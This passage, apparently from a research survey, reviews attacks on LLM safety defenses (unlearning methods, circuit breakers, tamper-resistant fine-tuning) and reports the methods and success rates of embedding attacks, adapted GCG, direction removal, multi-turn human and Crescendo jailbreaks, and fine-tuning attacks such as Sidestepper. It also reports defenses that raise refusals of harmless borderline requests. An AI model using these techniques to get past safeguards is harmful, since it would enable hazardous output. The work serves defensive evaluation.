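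NPO resisted better than RMU and DPO in every row except the last, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But the table somewhat overstates NPO's resistance. Its fine-tuning row uses five hazardous examples, and ten harmless ones worked better, raising the NPO model to 52.7 percent and recovering 66 percent of what it had lost. A thousand harmless examples reversed the entire loss in all three models. Łucki and colleagues also adapted GCG specifically for RMU, so the attack may have been less well suited to NPO.

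NPO's resistance also came with a loss of general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1 to 52.1, a loss of about a sixth of the original model's margin over guessing, while RMU's fell by only one point. This loss can't fully explain the resistance. A model that has become worse at everything will recover less on any one subject, but the DPO model lost even more general ability, falling to 49.7, and attacks still recovered more of its hazardous knowledge.

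### The black-box objection

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers, where customers cannot delete weights or edit activations. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning afterwards, before deploying it. Most of the attacks in the table therefore fall outside what RMU was designed to prevent.

The objection is a sound defense of using RMU behind an API. But Li and colleagues also claimed that RMU removes knowledge, and the objection doesn't defend that claim because it is about the weights. They suggested that unlearning could remove hazardous knowledge from open models before release, although they did not claim that it would withstand retraining.

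Limiting attackers to black-box access does not guarantee safety either. An attacker needs the weights to find text with adapted GCG, but anyone can then send that text as a prompt. Łucki and colleagues also disguised the words that triggered RMU's noise, using the model's internal activity to decide which words to alter. On these altered questions the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model, whereas random alterations had hardly helped. The altered questions also transferred directly to other models, raising the scores of the NPO and DPO models and improving the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral by up to 29 percent.

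Simpler prompts are much less effective. Łucki and colleagues recovered little by paraphrasing or translating questions, and Doshi and Stickland recovered only moderate amounts of knowledge with black-box techniques. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods with prompt attacks and found that RMU was robust but ELM leaked knowledge. An evaluator limited to such prompts would probably have passed RMU, though human testers have since broken it in ordinary conversation.

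### Knowledge recovered or taught anew

Fine-tuning raises a different doubt, because the extra training may have taught the model the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, argue that some tests put substantial new information into the model and so cannot show what it had kept. This is a problem for experiments that retrain on related material. For example, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, got an unlearned model to produce harmful knowledge after training it on public medical articles, which might contain part of what the model was missing.

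Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. They collected facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts, the retraining should not help the model recall the remaining fifth. If the model had only learned to withhold them, retraining it to give some of them might restore the rest.

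Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and their unlearning methods were RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge that the model had acquired in its original training, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method. This measure does not subtract what a model would score by guessing, so it is more generous than the shares in the table above. Even so, the accuracy after retraining came close to its original level.

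As a check, Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to random names and trained a model that had never seen them on part of the list. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birthdays did little to help it guess the others. They also taught a model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three unlearning methods, retraining now recovered less than 35 percent. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts they have taught the model, and the result suggests such tests can make a method look better than it would on real knowledge.

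A low recovery rate in this experiment does not prove erasure, because unlearning could have hidden each fact separately, and retraining on some would then not recover the others. The method also needs independent facts, which makes it unsuitable for a skill such as programming. But a high recovery rate is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still there. The direction-removal attack supports the same conclusion without any retraining. It only subtracts averages taken over many questions, and those averages cannot supply the answers to particular ones.

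### Correct letters and usable help

Choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question doesn't show that a model can give someone useful instructions. Li and colleagues say that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) presents evidence from WMDP that requiring a letter as the answer suppresses refusal, so a model might pick the right option on a question that it would decline to discuss.

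The adapted GCG results deserve the most caution here. Łucki and colleagues could easily find text that made the RMU model converse normally about WMDP questions, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that produced the highest accuracy did not always restore fluent writing, so an attacker using them might have received the correct multiple-choice letter followed by gibberish.

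The objection is weaker for the direction-removal attack, because Arditi and Chughtai found that removing even a single direction mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a fair test of whether the model retains the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, for example, suppressing one internal feature stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but not from understanding it. A test of writing alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost the language.

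### Unlearning as a jailbreak defense

Some researchers use unlearning to defend against jailbreaks in general, rather than to remove a particular field of knowledge. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that a defense should target harmful answers because they are much alike, whereas jailbreak prompts vary enormously. They trained two open models to unlearn the answers to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, then attacked the models with 100 different requests. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell from over 70 percent to under 10 percent.

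Their results also show why the choice of attack matters. On the model Mistral-7B, their variant of NPO reduced GCG's success rate from 87 percent to 5, but that of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompts, fell only from 73 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to open-ended requests, such as propaganda, which draw on knowledge too scattered to erase. They also found that the training had made openings such as "Here's a plan" very unlikely in reply to harmful requests. Standard GCG searches for prompts that produce such an opening, while PAIR does not depend on a fixed one. GCG may therefore have scored low partly because the defense had made its target too unlikely to reach, as happened with RMU.

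Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, examined how jailbreaks get past this kind of unlearning. In an unlearned model, they found little overlap in the middle layers between the parameters that matter for successful jailbreaks and those that matter for plain harmful requests. Unlearning on plain requests had missed the parts of the model that the jailbreaks used. Their remedy, which resembles adversarial training, is to repeatedly collect attacks that still work on the current model, trace the internal route that each takes to a harmful reply, and train the model to refuse there.

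JPU reduced the success rate of a mixed set of jailbreak prompts from 21 to 4 percent on Llama 2, but only from 16 to 12 percent on Llama 3. JPU's tracing starts from the word "Sure", which often begins a compliant reply. The main comparison uses established attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, whereas an adaptive test of JPU would look for harmful replies that begin some other way.

### Testing since 2024

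Deeb and Roger asked developers of unlearning methods to state whether they mean to remove knowledge or only make it harder to reach, and to attack their own methods if they mean to remove it. Only some later work has done so. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a November 2026 paper on a new unlearning method, measures forgetting on WMDP by plain question-answering accuracy and claims an advantage over RMU on that basis. The refusal-trained model of Łucki and colleagues would have passed the same test. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, criticizes the assumption behind this test that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

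Independent testers have been quicker to use these attacks on unlearned models. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes direction removal as a standard recovery attack on such models and applies it to LUNAR, a newer unlearning method. The tester first compared the weights before and after unlearning and found that LUNAR had changed them almost entirely along one direction. Removing that direction brought back all the forgotten answers in the test set. The tester then looked for a version that would work without the original model, starting from the refusal-direction method of Arditi and colleagues.

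## Circuit breakers under attacks they were not trained on

Circuit breakers extend RMU's idea from unlearning hazardous knowledge to blocking harmful replies on any subject. Zou and colleagues trained them on harmful text, without using any particular attack, and hoped they would also stop future attacks. They reasoned that the model's internal activity behind a harmful reply does not depend on the prompt that elicited it. Several attacks developed against refusal-trained models have since tested that assumption.

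### Two training sets and two losses

Training uses a circuit breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of text that the model should handle as before. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to keep it doing so. They also deleted the user's request from some harmful examples, leaving only the reply, to train the model for cases where it has failed to refuse.

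For a text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\,h_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)\qquad \mathcal L_r=\lVert h(x_r)-h_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity of the frozen original model, and $h_{\text{cb}}$ is that of the model being trained. The cosine is 1 when the two activities point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the first loss pushes activity on harmful text away from its original direction only until the two are at right angles. The second loss keeps activity on retained text close to the original.

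At step $t$ of $T$, the training minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal L_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The weight is almost entirely on redirecting harmful activity at first, and the two losses count equally by the end. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activity toward a fixed random vector, as RMU does, but that training did not converge.

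They tested two models on HarmBench requests under nine attacks and with no attack. The table gives some of the attack success rates in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
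| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers reduced general ability only slightly. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on internal activity. Every attack had a success rate of zero against Cygnet except the one on input embeddings, which succeeded 7.9 percent of the time.

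Their paper already contained two signs of where the method might fail. It covered only single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one prompt. And when they trained separate models on different categories of harm, each model's resistance depended largely on how close the test category was to its training data.

### Attacks on the input embeddings

Before a language model's first layer processes a token, the model converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing a prompt can only use the embeddings of real tokens, but someone with the weights can feed in any numbers, including ones that match no word. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this freedom against refusal-trained models. They placed artificial embeddings $e$ after the request and adjusted them step by step:

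$$e^{t+1}=e^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{e} L(F(x\,\Vert\,e^{t}),\,y)\big)$$

The request's embeddings are $x$, the bars join the two sequences, and $F$ gives the model's predictions. The loss $L$ measures how far the predictions are from $y$, an opening that agrees to the request. Each step is almost the same as in PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers. The sign is reversed because the attacker wants a small loss, and there is no projection because nothing limits the size of the change. The embedding attack needed only nine steps on average to produce the agreeing opening.

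Schwinn and colleagues also collected replies throughout the search. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 68.5 percent of requests when they counted only the reply from the step where the opening first appeared, and on 100 percent when a success at any step counted. They judged a reply successful if it contained no stock refusal phrases, a lenient test that nonsense can pass.

They then attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5 percent of their questions about the books. The unlearned model answered 3.6 percent, and the attack raised this to 30.9 percent. But the attack had many chances at each question, and sampling 100 replies without it reached 27.8 percent, so the artificial embeddings added little to repeated asking on this test.

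Zou and colleagues included an embedding attack in their own evaluation, and the table shows its low success rates. Later in 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made small changes to that attack and reran it with the original evaluation script. The modified attack succeeded on every request against both models with circuit breakers. They checked 20 replies by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Among 20 replies that the judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful, so the judge was probably not inflating the result.

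Schwinn and Geisler generated several replies per request, so some of the increase may come from the extra replies. This is a fair way to count for a model with published weights, since an attacker can generate as many replies as they like.

### A different goal for the prompt search

Unlike an embedding attack, GCG produces text that someone could type. But it usually optimizes for an agreeing first line, and a model with circuit breakers can write that line and then become incoherent. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, had found a similar problem with refusal-trained models, some of which agreed in the first line and refused in the next.

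To solve this, they first fine-tune a copy of the target model on 2,500 harmful replies until it stops refusing. They then search for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy, matching either its output probabilities or its internal activity. The copy is used only during the search, and the finished attack is ordinary text sent to the unmodified model. The search also favors text to which several models assign high probability, because filters can easily catch the gibberish that GCG produces. On refusal-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the attack succeeded on more than 93 percent of requests. Łucki and colleagues later adapted it to attack RMU.

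In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), Thompson and Sklar report that the version of the attack guided by internal activity also broke Zou and colleagues' model easily, even when the text had to be fluent. *FLRT* calls these experiments initial and gives no success rate.

Thompson and Sklar also tried a simpler change, keeping the usual kind of search but replacing the agreeing first line with one that starts directly on the instructions. This worked, and they called it a moderate vulnerability. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a reader objected that they had chosen and tested the new opening on the same single request. Thompson replied that it was only the fourth opening he had tried. The reader was more interested in how much work a defense adds for the attacker, and would have counted even a fourfold increase in GCG runs per success as a very strong result. The reader was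 right that a single example is weak evidence of how much work an attack takes.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested a new goal on many requests. Instead of the probability that a prompt $\tilde x$ produces one fixed opening, they maximized the expected harmfulness of whatever the model actually writes:

$$\max_{\tilde x} P(y_{\text{opening}}\mid\tilde x)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{\tilde x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\big[\text{harmfulness}(y)\big]$$

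At each step, the attack generates a few replies to the current prompt, and a judge model scores them. The search then changes the prompt to make the more harmful replies more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. This new objective raised GCG's success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 2 to 50 percent. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100 percent with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

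### Human attackers with only a chat window

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could argue that most of this evidence is irrelevant, because its customers can't feed embeddings into the model or compute gradients. Zou and colleagues themselves call the embedding attack unrealistically strong. An attack that uses only the chat interface is a better test for such a company.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to run that test in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The testers could hold long conversations and choose among three settings for how random the replies were, but they could not see the model's internals or write its replies. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three tried the same request independently. A second person and then GPT-4o had to confirm every success.

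The study used 240 HarmBench requests and four defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B. The defenses were circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT (a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity), and DERTA (which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply). The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of six automated attacks succeeded.

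| Defense | Human testers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 (from Zou and colleagues' own tests) |

The paper's abstract reports over 70 percent attack success against defenses with previously reported single-digit rates. That describes LAT and Cygnet. Circuit breakers alone held up better, and DERTA had already failed against the automated attacks in this study. Cygnet had looked stronger than plain circuit breakers in automated tests, but human attackers broke it more often, reversing the ranking.

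The human testers could use several turns, while every automated attack used one and ran with its default settings. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, so the study can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of a longer conversation. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated columns directly for such reasons. But the human results alone are enough to answer the company, because people got past circuit breakers on just over half of the requests without access to the weights. A successful attempt took 13.9 minutes on average.

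The objection holds for the embedding attack, which no customer could run. The attack's original scores also predicted the human results poorly, since Cygnet had done slightly better on that test than plain circuit breakers. But Zou and colleagues claimed to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, and an attack on the weights is a reasonable test of that broader claim.

The testers' comments suggest how they succeeded. Several noticed that certain words made the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish, which forced them to restart the conversation. They learned to avoid those words or to approach the subject through questions that were harmless on their own. Keywords had set off the noise in RMU models in much the same way.

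Li, Han and colleagues also tested RMU on Llama 3, using 43 WMDP biology questions rewritten so that the model had to write out the information, unlike in the multiple-choice results of Łucki and colleagues. The testers had no training in biosecurity and found this harder, so the researchers removed the 30-minute limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to eleven more questions (25.6 percentage points) than all six automated attacks combined.

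After removing sensitive material, the researchers published the successful attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts.

### Why long conversations work

An automated attack called Crescendo does something similar without a human tester. It starts with harmless questions and refers back to the model's answers, moving a little closer to the forbidden content each time. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran it at Microsoft 20 times on each of ten harmful goals, with another language model writing the prompts. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, 54.2 percent of attempts succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model. The automatic scoring did not always match the researchers' judgment, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand for closer study.

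They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity for examples from the circuit breaker set and the retain set. It distinguished harmful from harmless single-turn examples with 99.9 percent accuracy. They then applied it to the final, harmful reply of each Crescendo conversation while varying how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. With only the last exchange visible, the classifier usually marked many of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually reduced that number sharply, and with the whole conversation visible, the classifier marked most of the tokens as harmless.

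The wording of the reply was the same every time, so the activity behind a harmful reply depends on what came before it. This contradicts the assumption behind Zou and colleagues' method. Circuit breakers had learned to redirect the activity that harmful text causes in short exchanges, but Crescendo produced the same text through different activity.

The number of turns may matter less than the context they create. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into a single prompt, the classifier's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. An attacker could not easily start with such a prompt, because they would have to write the model's replies themselves. But the result suggests that an evaluator should vary the context around a harmful request as well as the number of messages.

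### Retraining and the cost in refusals

An obvious fix is to add long conversations to the circuit breaker set. Lu, Liu and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B in *X-Boundary* (2025) and tested the result against three multi-turn attacks. Crescendo's success rate fell from 34 percent on the original model to 10 percent, and ActorAttack's fell from 58.5 to 16.5 percent. But the retrained model also refused 36 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, up from 8 percent.

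Thompson and Sklar had already found this problem in the original circuit breakers, which raised Llama 3's refusals on OR-Bench from 4 to 38.5 percent. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise, from 2.2 to 6.2 percent, on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, while OR-Bench concentrates on the borderline requests where a defense is most likely to make mistakes. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson gave an example in which the model refused a Covid patient's request for help getting treatment "without breaking the law". Another commenter doubted that the model was only reacting to keywords, since it also caught harmful requests that contained none.

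These refusals affect how much credit a defense deserves for a low attack success rate, because any model can become harder to attack by refusing more requests of every kind. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the refusal rate and the attack success rate on the same version of the model.

Lu and colleagues traced the extra refusals to a gap in the training. Nothing in the two original losses separates harmful activity from the activity of harmless requests on similar subjects, so training that disrupts one also disrupts the other. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) identifies the same gap and proposes a loss based on relative distances between harmful and harmless examples. Lu and colleagues added a third loss to the original two:

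$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{cb}}(x_{\text{refusal}}),\,h(x_{\text{borderline}}))\big)$$

Part of the training for X-Boundary pushes the model's activity during refusals of harmful requests away from its activity during helpful answers to borderline ones. It uses refusals because the rest of the training moves most harmful activity toward them. X-Boundary defended against Crescendo and ActorAttack as well as the retrained circuit breakers did, and refusals on OR-Bench returned to 8 percent. Refusals on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts, remained at about 29 percent, twice the original model's rate.

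X-Boundary has also held up fairly well against newer attacks. Jailbreaks from *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark, succeeded on 62.1 percent of attempts against Llama 3.1 8B and 18.1 percent with X-Boundary. But those conversations were not designed to defeat X-Boundary. An adapted attack might, for example, look for contexts in which a harmful reply produces the same activity as the borderline answers that the third loss is meant to protect.

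Later papers still use circuit breakers as a baseline. *Reactivating Alignment* (October 2026) calls their performance against various attacks surprisingly strong but notes the excess refusals. Such comparisons also depend on which version researchers test. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the model Zou and colleagues released scored 0.76 points above the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench, whereas a model retrained with their published recipe scored 0.18 points below it. The cause is unknown, so results for the released model may not hold for circuit breakers trained by others.

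## One fine-tuning attack against many protections for open models

Circuit breakers, like refusal training, offer little protection once an attacker can change a model's weights. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can be enough to stop an open model from refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that the developer can't block harmful prompts or replies because users have direct access to the model. Companies that keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model have a similar problem, since the customers supply the training data.

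Some developers have therefore tried to make the weights themselves resist further training.

### TAR, training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. Adversarial training of an image classifier attacks the images at every training step. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), attacks the weights instead. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for a few dozen steps, measures how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. It minimizes

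$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attacked copy is dangerous, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the original model has lost general ability, and the two $\lambda$s balance the two losses.

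The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ affects how long the protection lasts. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training loss as large as possible, the loss spiked for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Training the model so that an attacked copy's next-token predictions on hazardous text would be as uncertain as possible worked better, keeping the attacker's loss high throughout.

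On Llama 3 8B, TAR reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 to 28.1 percent. Accuracy rose to 35.2 percent on average across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9 percent for a model protected by RMU. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did less well, with jailbreak prompts succeeding on 63.9 percent of requests after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

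### Small changes that undid TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on TAR using its developers' code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60 percent, close to the level before TAR.

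Tamirisa and colleagues later found part of the explanation. A bug in a widely used software library had overridden their seeds, so their tests used only orderings that had occurred during TAR's training. With the bug fixed, TAR still held up consistently for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps the result depended on the seed.

Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR sometimes worked. They found extremely large gradients in the first steps of an attack, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. Starting the training more gently avoided this, and the attack then succeeded reliably. Thermometer encoding had similarly protected image classifiers by disrupting the attacker's search.

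Averaging the results also made TAR look stronger. The original evaluation covered 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Both broke the defense but hardly affected the average.

TAR also had side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model scored 4.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, down from 74.4 percent. It often wrote nonsense in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did.

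Fine-tuning gave conflicting evidence about whether the hazardous knowledge was gone. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on economics texts, its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. But when Qi and colleagues trained it on text covering the knowledge that TAR was designed to leave intact, most of the lost accuracy returned. Brief fine-tuning had similarly restored knowledge to other unlearned models.

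Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. Its results still depend heavily on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, under the same attack. A test with only the first seed would have favored RepNoise, whose harmful score was 15.74 with that seed but 44.35 and 36.91 with the next two. BECON's score stayed between 24.57 and 27.47.

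### Fifteen defenses and two strategies

Qi and colleagues mostly varied the details of ordinary fine-tuning. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, changed the attack's objective. They began by asking what an attacker needs, and wrote the answer as two conditions:

$$L_h(\theta_{\text{atk}})\le\tau_h\quad\text{and}\quad L_c(\theta_{\text{atk}})\le\tau_c$$

The harmful loss $L_h$ is low when the attacked model gives harmful answers, and the capability loss $L_c$ is low when it still does ordinary tasks well. The thresholds $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$ are the highest losses the attacker would accept. The attack must meet both thresholds because a model that has stopped refusing but can only write gibberish is useless to the attacker.

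A defense can therefore work by making either condition fail. Of the 15 defenses that Zloczower and colleagues examined, 12 use anchoring, which is meant to keep $L_h$ high however long the attacker trains. The other three use self-destruction, which is meant to make $L_c$ rise as $L_h$ falls.

An example of anchoring is the smoothness-based unlearning of Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They train the model to forget even after the worst small change $\delta$ to its weights:

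$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the hazardous material, $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept everything else, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so Fan and colleagues approximate it with a single gradient step, which gives

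$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

The extra term penalizes a steep gradient, so training ends in a flat region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the forgetting. But this gives no guarantee against an attacker who moves the weights further than $\rho$.

Other anchoring defenses differ in how they approximate the attack. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that the training survives similar disturbances later. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the model for any progress the step makes, while TAR simulates many steps.

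Among the self-destruction defenses, CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, but trains the model to answer harmless prompts with a fixed error token after that step. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who removes this behavior through training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients of $L_h$ and $L_c$ point in opposing directions, which means every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

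The strategies are less distinct than the classification suggests. Zloczower and colleagues class TAR as anchoring, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR stops an attack from recovering hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also loses general ability.

### The combined objective

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all 15 defenses prepare for an attacker who minimizes only $L_h$. Their attack, Sidestepper, minimizes

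$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta)=L_h(\theta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

by training on harmful examples together with ordinary instructions and answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about general ability.

The second term helps the attacker overcome anchoring. Anchoring puts the model where the gradient of $L_h$ is tiny or misleading, but it doesn't flatten the gradient of $L_c$. Following that gradient can carry the weights out of the protected region, where the gradient of $L_h$ may become useful again. Zloczower and colleagues illustrate this with a copy of Qwen3 8B protected by Vaccine. After one round of training on $L_h$ alone, the harmful loss was 1.96, and four more rounds lowered it only to 1.93. With the combined objective, it was 1.79 after one round and 1.74 after five, even though part of the training was devoted to general ability.

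Against self-destruction, the second term steers the attacker away from the trap. SEAM shows how this could work. Suppose that the gradients of $L_h$ and $L_c$ have the same length $\lVert g\rVert$ and meet at an angle $\varphi$. A small step of size $\eta$ on $L_h$ alone changes the capability loss by about $-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2\cos\varphi$. SEAM makes $\cos\varphi$ negative, so this change is an increase and the model gets worse. A step on the combined objective, with $\lambda=1$, changes both losses by the same amount:

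$$\Delta L_h=\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,(1+\cos\varphi)$$

Both losses now fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed, in which case they cancel and the attack stalls. SEAM could therefore still slow the attack considerably if it made the gradients almost exactly opposed. Zloczower and colleagues did not test this because they did not attack SEAM.

### Results on six defenses

Zloczower and colleagues ran Sidestepper on six defenses without tuning it separately for each. They tested five on three base models and the sixth, Fan and colleagues' unlearning, on the one protected model its developers had released. They then gave each attacked model 18,189 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails collection. The harmful-response score is the share of replies, from 0 to 1, that a classifier judged harmful.

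For comparison, they also ran the attack that each defense's developers had used, with harmful data from the same source. The table shows how much each attack raised the score above the protected model's, with the developers' attack first and Sidestepper second.

| Defense | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.157 / 0.200 | 0.102 / 0.307 | 0.340 / 0.416 |
| Vaccine | −0.002 / 0.701 | 0.025 / 0.500 | 0.636 / 0.707 |
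| VAA | 0.565 / 0.707 | 0.439 / 0.239 | 0.684 / 0.705 |
| CTRAP | 0.029 / 0.229 | 0.020 / 0.324 | 0.075 / 0.375 |
| SDD | 0.570 / 0.705 | 0.689 / 0.691 | 0.785 / 0.693 |

On the unlearned model, the developers' attack raised the score by 0.675 and Sidestepper raised it by 0.738. Sidestepper raised the score in every case, by 0.200 to 0.738. General ability, averaged over four standard tests, rose sharply on the unlearned model and changed by between −0.018 and +0.065 on the others.

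These results show that all six defenses can fail, but they are weaker evidence that the combined objective causes the failures. The developers' attacks had already undone VAA, SDD, the unlearned model, and Vaccine on Llama 3.1. Sidestepper clearly outperformed those attacks against CTRAP, against Vaccine on the other two models, and against Booster on Qwen3. It did worse than the developers' attack in two cases. In one of them, VAA on Qwen3, its three runs varied so much that the standard deviation (0.285) was larger than the average rise.

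The two attacks also used different amounts of data. Sidestepper trained on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples, whereas the developers' attack on SDD used only 100 harmful ones. For Booster, Vaccine, VAA and CTRAP, only a tenth of the developers' attack data was harmful. Some of Sidestepper's advantage may therefore come from having more harmful examples. Earlier tests also did not always use purely harmful data, although the argument about a naive attacker might suggest that they did. A cleaner test would use the same harmful examples and settings with and without the capability term. The Vaccine experiment on Qwen3 comes closest, but it covers only one defense on one model.

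The results also don't include an unprotected model under the same attack. Without that comparison, Booster's rise of 0.200 on Llama 2 could mean either that the defense failed or that it still blocked much of the harm.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend testing every new defense against at least the combined objective. This is good advice even if the capability term explains only part of the results, because the objective matches what an attacker wants and a run takes about an hour on one GPU.

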